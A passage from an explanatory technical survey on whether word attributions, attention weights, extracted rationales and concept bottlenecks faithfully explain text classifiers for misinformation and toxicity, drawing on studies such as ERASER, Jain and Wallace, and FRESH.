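A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. In the garlic post, hiding "shocking" and "cure" leaves only "garlic", which scores 0.10, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. Keeping only "shocking" and "cure" leaves a score of 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. These are good results, but they depend only on which words are ranked highest. Single-word removal, LIME's linear fits and SHAP give the words different scores, but all rank "shocking" and "cure" above "garlic", so they get the same two results.

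The two measures can also disagree. If either of two phrases in a post is enough for a high score, an explanation that names only one does well on sufficiency, because that phrase alone keeps the score high, but badly on comprehensiveness, because the other phrase keeps the score high when the first is removed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that such conflicts arise because "faithfulness" is an incompletely specified relation. Each test treats the explanation as a particular claim about the model and checks whether the model's behaviour matches it.

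Researchers also have to choose how many words to remove. DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Others remove one word at a time and average the drops in score, a measure called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). If a program removes "cure", then "shocking", then "garlic", the score after each removal is 0.60, 0.80 and 0.80 below its original value, for an average drop of 0.73. Removing "shocking" first gives an average drop of 0.70.

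On FEVER, an ERASER dataset of claims to be checked against source texts, LIME's rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.212 and a sufficiency of 0.014, compared with 0.034 and 0.122 for random rankings. On film reviews, LIME was more faithful than a simple gradient on both measures but less plausible, as it agreed less with the words that people had marked (0.280 against 0.385). DeYoung and colleagues called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question and offered their measures as a starting point. Researchers still use them, for example in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026).

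### Deletion tests also use unnatural texts

Like LIME and SHAP, a deletion test runs the classifier on texts with missing words, so it has the same problem of unnatural inputs. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an extreme example. A developer trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then tests an explanation by replacing the word with BERT's mask marker. Every test then depends on the classifier's score for the marker alone. The marker never appeared in the labelled examples, so its score depends largely on the initial weights and the training settings.

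Hase and colleagues concede that replacing the word did lower this particular model's score, but they object to how people interpret the fall. People take it as evidence of what the classifier learned from its data, when part of it may come from the model's random starting point.

Their remedy is to add randomly masked copies of the training texts, with the same labels, so that the classifier is also trained on text with gaps. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. It also requires retraining the classifier, which an outside auditor cannot do. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a milder alternative that blanks out only part of each token's embedding, depending on the token's attribution. This keeps the input closer to the original, but a partly blank embedding does not correspond to any word either.

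Deletion tests may also favour methods that work by deletion. Hase and colleagues searched directly for the words that did best on the tests. With the same computing budget, neither LIME nor Integrated Gradients consistently beat a search that tried random sets of words and kept the best. Trying out deletions may therefore work better than computing attributions for anyone who mainly wants words that pass a deletion test.

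### A comparison on two misinformation classifiers

Siwek and colleagues applied deletion tests to classifiers trained on ISOT, the dataset whose "real" articles all come from Reuters. They trained two older types of neural network, an LSTM and a CNN. The LSTM reads an article in order and carries information forward from word to word, while the CNN looks for patterns in windows of five words. Both took up to 750 words and returned the probability that the article was true. SHAP used 100 masked versions of each article, LIME about 1,000, and Integrated Gradients typically 32 to 50 steps. To remove a word, they replaced it with the padding symbol that normally fills out short articles.

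| Classifier | Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | AOPC (higher is better) | Words removed before the label changes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | SHAP | 0.086 | 0.491 | 0.473 | 9.47 | 4.69 |
| LSTM | LIME | 0.007 | 0.508 | 0.440 | 9.65 | 4.45 |
| LSTM | Integrated Gradients | 0.014 | 0.503 | 0.441 | 9.85 | 24.34 |
| CNN | SHAP | 0.127 | 0.399 | 0.528 | 4.93 | 1.25 |
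| CNN | LIME | 0.173 | 0.226 | 0.616 | 4.95 | 0.74 |
| CNN | Integrated Gradients | 0.287 | 0.201 | 0.650 | 4.78 | 0.16 |

SHAP did best on the LSTM and Integrated Gradients did best on the CNN, by all four measures of quality. Siwek and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every classifier and that the differences between methods on each classifier are moderate. The average numbers of words removed are all multiples of one sixtieth, so the sample was probably only 60 articles, and some of the differences may be noise.

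The LSTM results are also hard to interpret. Removing SHAP's top-ranked words one at a time lowered the score by 0.473 on average, but removing all of them lowered it by only 0.086. Either the score fell and then largely recovered, or the two columns were calculated differently. Another problem is that the published formulas use the probability that an article is true, whichever label the classifier gave it. Removing the right words from an article labelled fake should raise that probability, so a good explanation would get a negative score. ERASER avoids this by using the probability of the class that the classifier predicted.

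Siwek and colleagues warn against comparing scores between classifiers because the scores depend on properties of the classifier as well as on the explanation. The twentyfold difference in Integrated Gradients scores therefore doesn't show that the method explains the CNN twenty times better than the LSTM. Padding symbols in the middle of an article may also disturb an LSTM more than a CNN, since an LSTM accumulates context as it processes the text.

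Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that the comparison would fail even without this disturbance. They define two linear models, each with four inputs equal to 1. The first model's weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second's are 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The weights of a linear model are perfect attributions, yet average comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The second model scores higher only because it relies mostly on one input, and removing that input eliminates most of its output.

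An incomplete explanation can even score higher than a complete one. The additive classifier with the same Shapley values as the garlic classifier has no interaction, so the list describes it completely. The list omits the garlic classifier's interaction. Yet when "shocking", then "cure", then "garlic" are removed, the average fall is 0.70 for the garlic classifier and only 0.63 for the additive one.

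Real classifiers differ in the same way. On short restaurant and business reviews, Edin and colleagues found that the highest comprehensiveness any ranking could reach was around 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first but poor for the second. They propose rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that classifier and text. Rescaling often changed which classifier appeared to have the more faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the order of the methods within a classifier. The rankings within each half of Siwek and colleagues' table are therefore more trustworthy than any comparison between the halves. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine learning venues that had compared unscaled scores across models.

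### Explaining a toxicity classifier's mistakes

Averages are of little use for judging the cases where a moderator most needs help. Dhara and Sheth (2026) examined a toxic-comment classifier's individual errors in *Beyond Accuracy*. Detecting toxic comments resembles detecting misinformation in that a platform acts on a text's score. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT, on 20,000 comments from news sites and tested it on 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 94%, but most of the test comments were harmless. Of the 314 comments it flagged as toxic, 118 were false positives, and it missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments.

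In the false positives, SHAP tended to attribute most of the prediction to a single swear word or political term. One was a sarcastic comment about a politician who supposedly looked down on the "deplorable masses". The false negatives were mostly indirect or rhetorical insults, and their attributions were weak and scattered. Integrated Gradients generally spread its scores over more words than SHAP did, which made its explanations harder to use. In one correctly classified harmless comment, the words it scored highest were "away", "war" and "to".

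Dhara and Sheth conclude that the classifier relies heavily on explicit trigger words. This is plausible, but their evidence consists of selected examples, and they chose a qualitative assessment over faithfulness tests. SHAP's concentrated scores might reflect either the classifier or SHAP itself, since Integrated Gradients gave more diffuse scores for the same model. They could have tested the 118 false positives with one classifier call each, by deleting the supposed trigger word and checking whether the flag disappeared.

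### Agreement between methods

Some researchers treat agreement between two methods as a substitute for such a test. In *Misinformation Detection using Large Language Models with Explainability*, Patel, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa and a smaller model, DistilBERT, on COVID-19 claims and celebrity news. They used LIME to explain single predictions and SHAP to summarise words' influence across the dataset. Both methods gave high scores to "vaccine", "hoax" and "fake". The paper concludes that this agreement supports the reliability of the system's decisions, but reports no test of faithfulness.

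Agreement between explanation methods is some evidence that their scores match the classifier. *XALIGN* (2026), which compares explanation methods on credit data and other tables, argues that a pattern found by several methods is less likely to be an artifact of one technique, though this does not prove the pattern correct. The argument is strongest when the methods could have failed independently, but LIME and SHAP are too similar for that. Both hide words and fit additive scores to the results. If hiding words breaks the grammar and the classifier reacts to that, both methods can attribute the effect to the hidden words.

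For the garlic post, LIME's equal-weight coefficients and the Shapley values differ by less than 0.01 for every word, but neither list shows the interaction between "shocking" and "cure".

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested LIME and SHAP on tables of house and wine data and found both weak on the wine data. On a rank-based measure of faithfulness, where random attributions score about 0, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 for the housing models, but only 0.29 and 0.31 for the wine models. Using one method to check the other on the wine data would have meant comparing two poor explanations.

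Another weakness of Patel and colleagues' study is that it compares explanations of individual posts with a summary of the whole dataset. A word can matter greatly in one post and little overall, so whether the two lists agree is weak evidence about any particular prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly argues that many widely used explanation methods should not be expected to match, because they compute different quantities. It cites earlier work in which the rankings from such methods had median correlations below 0.5. A disagreement is informative only if the methods share, among other things, the same baseline and the same way of altering the input.

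### Limits that better computation cannot remove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attributions cannot reliably answer some questions about a model, however accurately they are computed. Its main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness means that attributions add up to the change from the baseline score. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

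Suppose a user applies some rule to the attributions alone to predict whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the rule's lowest success rate among models whose score would rise and its lowest success rate among models whose score would fall add up to at most 1, a total that tossing a coin also achieves.

For example, suppose a model has one feature, and its score rises from 0.10 at the baseline to 0.95, then falls to 0.90 at the actual input. Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.80, the total change from the baseline. This suggests that more of the feature means a higher score, but a small increase from the actual input would lower it. The proof extends this idea by changing a model far from the input to produce any desired attribution, without changing its behaviour near the input. The same change works for every complete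 and linear method at once, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients can give a feature exactly the same attribution and both be misleading.

The theorem covers the worst case, and the methods might work better on real trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients, which use only the network's behavior near the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets but no better than chance on images. None of the datasets contained text. The theorem also assumes features with more than a few possible values, so it does not directly apply to words that are either present or hidden.

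The same kind of failure can still occur with words. The garlic classifier and its additive counterpart have identical Shapley values, but their scores fall on opposite sides of a 0.50 threshold once the writer deletes "shocking". Bilodeau and colleagues advise stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. Testing a deletion this way takes one call to the model, but broader questions take many more. In their example, checking ten features for any sizeable effect takes roughly 20,000 calls.

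In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) measure how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They start with every function the model might be that gives the observed prediction, then discard those that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex, where complexity means the ability to fit random labels. By this definition, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if it could be a decision tree of any depth. Both become informative for simpler models, such as functions whose gradients are limited and change slowly, or shallow trees. An explanation can also become informative if it is guaranteed to stay nearly the same for similar inputs. The proofs concern tabular data, and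 Günther and colleagues do not settle whether Integrated Gradients is informative.

This standard is demanding. If a model could be any differentiable function, even its exact score for one more input would count as uninformative, because the rest of the function could still be almost anything. Yet a moderator may only want to know the score for one edited post. The result is strongest as an objection to using a handful of local explanations to vouch for a classifier's general behaviour, as an auditor might be asked to do.

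*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when several features are correlated, scores for individual features can fail even for very simple functions, but scores for groups of features can succeed. In the garlic post, a single score for "shocking" and "cure" together would record the effect that the separate scores miss.

### Finding bugs with imperfect scores

Defenders of attributions reply that developers can use word scores to find bugs without a guarantee that the scores match the classifier. The scores only have to suggest where to look, and other evidence can confirm or reject the suggestion. For example, the header words LIME highlighted for the newsgroup classifier suggested a bug, which the training data confirmed.

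The test results support this modest claim. LIME's rankings on FEVER were far better than random ones, and even the weak scores for the wine models were well above zero. Dhara and Sheth's trigger words are useful leads, although no one has yet checked them by deleting them. But none of these studies measured whether developers with attributions find more bugs than developers who spend the same time reading misclassified posts. Günther and colleagues cite earlier work in which post-hoc explanations were hard to use even for debugging.

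A suspicious word in an explanation gives a developer something to check, but the absence of suspicious words does not show that the classifier is sound, because a feature with an attribution of zero can still affect the score. Outsiders have even less reason to be reassured, since whoever builds a model can also manipulate its explanations.

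## Attention weights and extracted passages as built-in explanations

Some researchers build the explanation into the classifier instead of running LIME, SHAP or Integrated Gradients on a finished one, so that users see weights or passages that played a part in the prediction. One way is to use attention, in which the network gives each word, sentence or comment a weight and averages their vectors using those weights. A single run of the classifier produces these weights, whereas LIME runs it on thousands of masked copies of the text. Another way is to select a passage first and then predict the label from that passage alone.

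### dEFEND weights sentences and comments

Shu, Cui and colleagues (2019) built *dEFEND*, a classifier that takes a news article and social media users' comments on it. Commenters often point out what is wrong with a story, so their remarks might help both to detect a false article and to explain the result.

dEFEND first encodes each sentence. Two GRUs, recurrent networks similar to LSTMs, process the sentence in opposite directions. Joining their outputs gives a vector *h*ₜ for each word that also reflects the rest of the sentence. An attention step then computes a weight for each word:

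αₜ = exp(uₜ · u_w) / Σₖ exp(uₖ · u_w), where uₜ = tanh(W_w hₜ + b_w)

The model learns W_w, b_w and u_w during training. The attention weights αₜ add up to 1, and the sentence's vector is the weighted sum Σ αₜhₜ. Another pair of GRUs runs over the sentence vectors, so each final vector *s*ᵢ also reflects the neighbouring sentences. A separate word encoder and attention step turn each comment into a vector *c*ⱼ.

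The next step compares every comment with every sentence. If the columns of *S* are the sentence vectors and the columns of *C* are the comment vectors, the affinity matrix is:

F = tanh(Cᵀ W S)

An article with 20 sentences and 50 comments has 1,000 entries in *F*, one per pair, each between −1 and 1. dEFEND uses *F* to mix information about the comments into the scoring of sentences, and the reverse:

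Hˢ = tanh(W_s S + (W_c C)F) and Hᶜ = tanh(W_c C + (W_s S)Fᵀ)

A softmax turns *Hˢ* into one weight per sentence, *a*ˢᵢ, and *Hᶜ* into one weight per comment, *a*ᶜⱼ. The classifier then predicts from the two weighted sums:

ŷ = softmax([Σ aˢᵢsᵢ , Σ aᶜⱼcⱼ] W_f + b_f)

The explanation consists of the sentences and comments with the highest weights.

On 415 articles checked by PolitiFact, dEFEND had an F1 of 0.928, compared with 0.881 for the best of seven other systems, a relative gain of 5.33%. On 5,816 articles from GossipCop, which checked celebrity news, the gain was 10.7% (0.755 against 0.682). The PolitiFact result is less certain because each of the five test sets contained only about 104 articles.

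To evaluate the explanations, Shu and colleagues showed crowdworkers 50 fake articles, each with the top five comments from dEFEND and from an earlier attention-based system. Three workers per article rated how well each comment explained why the article was fake. dEFEND scored 28.2% higher on NDCG, a measure that rewards placing the best-rated comments near the top, and 30.7% higher on precision, the share of the five comments that were good explanations. Shu and colleagues also compared dEFEND's ranking of sentences with that of ClaimBuster, a program that estimates how much a sentence needs fact-checking.

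These tests measure plausibility. The workers judged comments against the article, so they would have given the same ratings even if dEFEND had not used the comments in its prediction. ClaimBuster's ranking does not depend on dEFEND either. A deletion test on the top comment would have measured faithfulness.

In one published example, an article said that the Obama administration had granted citizenship to 2,500 Iranians, and dEFEND's top comment objected that a president has no power to do so. The comment is a good reason to doubt the article, but its weight was only 0.0160. The weights add up to 1, so other comments received more than 98% of the total. An irrelevant remark beginning "Walkaway from their" had a weight of 0.0080, almost as much as the 0.0086 of a comment that Shu and colleagues considered explanatory.

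*GCAN* (Lu and Li, 2020) adapted this design to tweets that people share without commenting. Its classifier pairs the words of a tweet with the profiles of up to 40 people who retweeted it, including their follower counts and whether their accounts are verified. The classifier's accuracy was 0.877 on one set of tweets and 0.908 on another, against 0.738 and 0.758 for the best competitors. The evidence for its explanations is a handful of examples. In a false tweet about Ebola, "breaking" and "strict" had high weights, which suggests that the classifier relied on tone. A second attention step pairs the words with a network of similar users. The prediction depends on this step too, but Lu and Li left it out of the explanations because people cannot easily interpret its features.

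### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show which words produced a prediction. They trained recurrent networks similar to dEFEND's encoders on film reviews, news articles, medical records and other texts. They argued that if the weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

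Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, and is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On the classification tasks, the average τ between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. Attention weights agreed similarly weakly with the effect of removing one word at a time. Agreement was much stronger in simpler networks that encoded each word separately, with averages between 0.65 and 0.81.

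Jain and Wallace then replaced the weights while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would change the output by no more than 0.01. In many texts, neither change made much difference. For one negative film review, the network had put most weight on "waste", but moving that weight to "was" left the score at 0.01. The main exception was medical records of patients with diabetes, where a few words determine the classification and shuffling the weights did change the prediction.

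Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the conclusion drawn from the replaced weights. A trained network computes its weights from the text, using parameters learned together with its other layers. Jain and Wallace set the weights by hand, separately for each text, so they did not show that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation does not make the first one false.

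Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed stricter tests of whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. The first gives every word equal weight. This lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news topics, so attention contributed little there and that dataset could not be used to answer the question. On the diabetes records, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test retrains the network with different random starting values to measure how much the weights vary by chance. They varied a great deal for diabetes records labelled negative, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those records less remarkable.

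Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while keeping their attention weights as different as possible. For each text, the network minimised:

(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention weights)

This worked. On long film reviews, one such network had an F1 of 0.906, as good as the original, although its attention weights differed from the original's by 0.405 on a scale that ends at about 0.69. But the new weights seemed to contain less information about the words. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave weights from several sources to a simple network that processes each word separately, and measured its F1:

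| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights carry information about which words matter, since another network can use them, but they don't uniquely explain the prediction, since a network with nearly the same outputs can have very different weights. The second result is more worrying for a moderator, because a developer could use a similar training method to hide a classifier's reliance on a publisher's name by moving attention elsewhere.

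Later work narrowed the disagreement. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) found that the same adversarial training could not produce different weights in question answering or in judging whether one sentence follows from another. The problem may therefore be worst in text classification, the task of a misinformation classifier. By then, the two sides had also agreed on a cause. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), Jain, Pinter and colleagues, including Wallace and Wiegreffe, called it misleading to display attention weights over the original words when the network had applied them to encoded ones.

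### A weight on an encoded word also covers its neighbours

By the time a network computes attention weights, the vector at each position contains information from other positions. Suppose an encoder simply blended the three words of "Shocking garlic cure" in these invented proportions:

| Vector at the position of | Share from "shocking" | Share from "garlic" | Share from "cure" | Attention weight |
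|---|---|---|---|---|
| "shocking" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| "garlic" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| "cure" | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Weighted average | 0.695 | 0.115 | 0.190 | |

A chart of the attention weights would show "cure" at 90%, but "cure" supplies only 19% of what the classifier receives, while "shocking" supplies nearly 70%. Real encoders combine words in more complicated ways, so nobody can read such shares off them. This mixing would explain why Jain and Wallace found better agreement between attention weights and other measures of word importance in networks that encode each word separately.

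dEFEND mixes information twice, first between words and then between sentences, so a high weight on the fourth sentence may reflect something in the third. In BERT, every block adds more mixing. Attention weights are also never negative, so a high weight on a comment does not indicate whether the comment raised or lowered the predicted probability that the article was fake.

### Selecting a passage before predicting

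A select-then-predict model avoids the mixing problem by deleting words before the predicting part encodes them. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. The first, the selector, marks each word *t* with *z*ₜ = 1 to keep it or 0 to drop it. The second, the predictor, receives only the kept words, which form the rationale. Nobody tells the selector which words are right. Training minimises the expected value of this cost:

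‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term is the squared error between the prediction enc(*z*, *x*) and the correct answer *y*. The second is a penalty for each word kept, and the third is a penalty for each switch between keeping and dropping, which discourages scattered selections. In tests on beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁. Keeping one four-word phrase in the middle of a review then adds a penalty of 8λ₁, with 4λ₁ for length and 4λ₁ for two switches. Keeping four separate words adds 20λ₁ because there are eight switches. For classification, *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) describes the same objective with cross-entropy, a standard measure of error for predicted probabilities, instead of squared error.

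Training is difficult because each word is either selected or not, so a small change to the selector may leave the selection unchanged. Even a 20-word text has more than a million possible selections, so Lei and colleagues sampled a few at a time and adjusted the selector to make those with lower loss more likely. On reviews that rated a beer's appearance, 96% of the selected words came from sentences that people had marked as about appearance, compared with 81% for words chosen by attention weights. These percentages again measure plausibility, though the model also guarantees that the predictor received no other words.

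Jain and colleagues simplified the training with a method called FRESH. They first train an ordinary classifier on full texts and score its words by attention weights or gradients. A simple rule then keeps the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous passage. Finally, they train a new classifier that only ever receives these extracts. The word scores need not be faithful to the first classifier, because the explanation concerns the second one. The table gives the best F1 for each approach:

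| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | Method of Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Results of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of full film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Checking answers against a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH lost little accuracy on longer texts but more on single sentences, where a fifth of the text may be only three or four words. Its results were also more stable than those of the older method, whose F1 on the film review sentences ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 depending on the random starting values.

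Jain and colleagues also asked people to label texts from the extracts alone. For film reviews, people were right 92% of the time with continuous extracts, but they were still right 84% of the time with random passages of the same length. For the task of checking answers against a passage, the figures were 69% and 65%. They acknowledge that FRESH does not readily show why it selected a passage or how the second classifier used it.

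### CofCED selects sentences from news reports

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A Coarse-to-fine Cascaded Evidence-Distillation Neural Network for Explainable Fake News Detection*, applied selection to misinformation. Their system, CofCED, takes a claim and up to 30 web reports found by searching for its keywords. It leaves out fact-checkers' articles, since a new claim may not have one yet. CofCED ranks the reports by their relevance to the claim and keeps at most 12 or 18 of them, depending on the dataset. It then computes a probability for each sentence in those reports:

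P(select) = σ(claim relevance + richness + salience − redundancy)

Here σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Richness estimates how informative the sentence is, salience how important it is within its report, and redundancy how much it repeats earlier selections. CofCED gave its highest probability, 0.9, to a sentence reporting Tasuku Honjo's denial when it was tested on the false claim that the Nobel laureate had called COVID-19 "man-made". The model learns from examples in which Yang and colleagues marked the sentences that most resembled fact-checkers' published justifications.

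Yang and colleagues tested CofCED on 2,012 Snopes claims with three possible labels and 12,590 PolitiFact claims with six. Its average F1 across labels was 51.07% on Snopes and 28.93% on PolitiFact, compared with 45.51% and 26.49% for the best earlier systems. dEFEND, tested on the same reports, scored 44.07% and 17.51%. Selecting reports and sentences improved CofCED's predictions, as its Snopes score fell to 44.98% without this step. Even the full system was wrong too often for a platform to act on its verdicts alone.

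Three annotators ranked explanations of 40 claims from each set on a scale from 1 (good) to 3 (poor). On the Snopes claims, CofCED's explanations averaged 1.94 overall, slightly better than a competing system's 1.99 but well behind the 1.52 for the fact-checkers' own justifications.

CofCED also lacks the guarantee of a strict select-then-predict model. Its final layer combines three vectors, one each for the claim, the selected sentences and all the reports, so a sentence the user never sees can affect the verdict through the third vector. Removing that vector would restore the guarantee but might reduce accuracy.

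### How a rationale can carry a hidden verdict

Even a strict select-then-predict model can mislead, because the selector has access to the whole text. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a selector that contains a complete black-box sentiment classifier. The selector keeps the first word of the text if the classifier's prediction is positive and the first two if it is negative. The predictor can then reproduce that prediction by counting words. The model is as accurate as the hidden classifier, but its rationale explains nothing. The penalties for length and scatter don't prevent this, because one or two adjacent words are barely penalized.

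A more natural-looking rationale can do the same. Suppose a hidden classifier labels posts as misleading whenever they contain "!!", and the selector keeps a different kind of phrase for each verdict:

| Post | Selected passage | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "Doctors confirm it!! Sip hot water and the virus washes into your stomach." | "the virus washes into your stomach" | Misleading |
| "Doctors confirm it. Sip hot water and the virus washes into your stomach." | "Doctors confirm it" | Not misleading |

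The predictor has learned to label a post "misleading" when the rationale contains a medical claim and the opposite when it mentions doctors. But the model flagged the first post because of its punctuation, as the second post gives the same advice without that punctuation and passes. A moderator who saw only the first post would wrongly conclude that the medical advice was the reason. A sufficiency test would not reveal the problem, because the predictor already received only the rationale.

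Information about the label can pass through a rationale without being part of its visible meaning, and such leakage can also affect named concepts. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) tested trained models for this leakage by training a separate network to predict the original model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. On long film reviews, the network was right 69% of the time for the method of Lei and colleagues and 54% for FRESH, where guessing would give 50%. On medical trials, however, FRESH leaked more than the older method (39% against 33%, with guessing at 33%).

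Jacovi and Goldberg note that this does not prove that the predictors used the positions. Positions can also be informative for innocent reasons, for example if critics tend to put harsh verdicts in the last paragraph. But the results show that training does not prevent such signals. FRESH has an obvious source of them, since its selections depend on a classifier that has already processed the full text.

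Zheng and colleagues also tested selectors by replacing one word of a film review sentence with a synonym, such as "story" with "narrative". Among cases where the prediction stayed the same, the rationale changed in 23% for a model of the kind Lei and colleagues built, and in 34% for a more accurate successor. In the successor, more than 70% of the changes affected words other than the one replaced. Graduate students who knew machine learning then studied ten examples and tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, close to chance.

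### Attempts to prevent leakage

One proposed remedy trains the selector to include all the relevant words, so that the label is hard to predict from the remaining text. Zheng and colleagues reply that a selector could include all of them and still add its signal, and the longer rationale would make the signal harder to notice.

Training the selector on passages people have marked, as CofCED does with sentences resembling fact-checkers' justifications, makes rationales more plausible but does not solve the problem either. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a film review that calls a movie about the history of Iran interesting but says the writer was "disappointed" by its short length. A selector could base a negative verdict on the word "Iran" but pass the classifier the word "disappointed", which a person would have marked. Such a bias becomes harder to detect as the selector gets better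 at imitating people.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order in a scheme called predict-select-verify. The predictor first classifies the full text, and a selector then looks for a passage that supports the decision. Finally, the program checks whether the predictor reaches the same decision from the passage alone. The selector can no longer influence the verdict, and the model keeps its full accuracy. For the first hot-water post, the check would reject "the virus washes into your stomach" if the predictor relied on "!!".

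The drawback is that the passage no longer limits what the predictor can use. Two passages might both pass the check, and the user would not know whether the predictor needed either. Zheng and colleagues also object that Jacovi and Goldberg's version of the scheme runs the model on texts with missing words, so it has the same weakness as LIME and deletion tests. They would still select the passage before making the prediction, but would require a selector that people can understand.

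## Classifiers that decide through named concepts

A select-then-predict model shows which words reached the predictor but not how the predictor used them. "Doctors confirm it" could count as an appeal to authority, a claim without a source, or just a phrase that was common in the training data. A concept bottleneck model gives a named property, such as "cites no source", as its reason instead of a passage.

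*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as two functions. The concept extractor *g* turns the input *x* into a list of concept values, ĉ = g(x), and the head *f* turns that list into a prediction, ŷ = f(ĉ), without receiving the text itself.

### Correcting a concept and recomputing the verdict

Suppose the head is a logistic regression with four concepts and these invented weights. The extractor has found the first three properties in a post:

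| Concept | Weight | Value from the extractor | Value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source cited | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensational wording | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Promises a cure | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Quotes a named expert | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | −1.5 | | |
| Raw score | | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Probability of "misleading" | | 0.86 | 0.57 |

A moderator opens the post and finds a source link that the extractor missed. The moderator changes the first value from 1 to 0, and the head recomputes the probability, which falls from 0.86 to 0.57. This correction is called an intervention. If the platform flags posts at 0.8 or above, this removes the flag. Changing either of the other two values to 0 instead would also remove it, since the probability would be 0.69 without the sensational wording and 0.73 without the promised cure.

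A person can use the weights to calculate the exact effect of each correction, which was not possible with the Shapley values for the garlic post. This works only because the head is a weighted sum. If the head is a neural network with a hidden layer, concepts can interact, and a person can no longer read the effect of a correction from a list of weights.

An intervention corrects a concept, but the verdict may still be wrong. The link may lead to a page that is just as wrong as the post, and neither the old score nor the new score of 0.57 reflects whether the linked page is accurate.

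Parisini and colleagues list three ways to train the two functions, which go back to work by Koh and colleagues in 2020. In independent training, *g* learns from texts with human-labelled concepts, and *f* learns separately from the human labels. In sequential training, *f* learns from the values that *g* produces. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise:

λ × (error on the concepts) + (error on the label)

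λ sets how much the concepts matter. At λ = 0, the model is an ordinary black box, even though its middle layer is labeled with concept names.

All three need texts in which someone has labelled every concept, and very few such texts exist for misinformation. The paper on PASTEL, the next system, reports finding only one dataset with many labelled credibility signals, and it contained 40 articles.

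### PASTEL asks nineteen questions about an article

*Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2023) avoided the shortage by having a language model label the concepts. Its system, PASTEL, uses 19 signals, mostly from a W3C Credible Web Community Group catalogue intended to help people and software recognise trustworthy content. Each signal is a flaw that counts against the article if the model finds it, such as missing evidence, a clickbait headline, spelling mistakes, polarising language or a title that does not match the article.

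For each article, PASTEL sends 19 separate prompts to a 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMa2. Each prompt contains the article's title, its text and one question, which the model must answer with "Yes", "No" or "Unsure". The model was not trained on these questions, and the prompts do not include its earlier answers.

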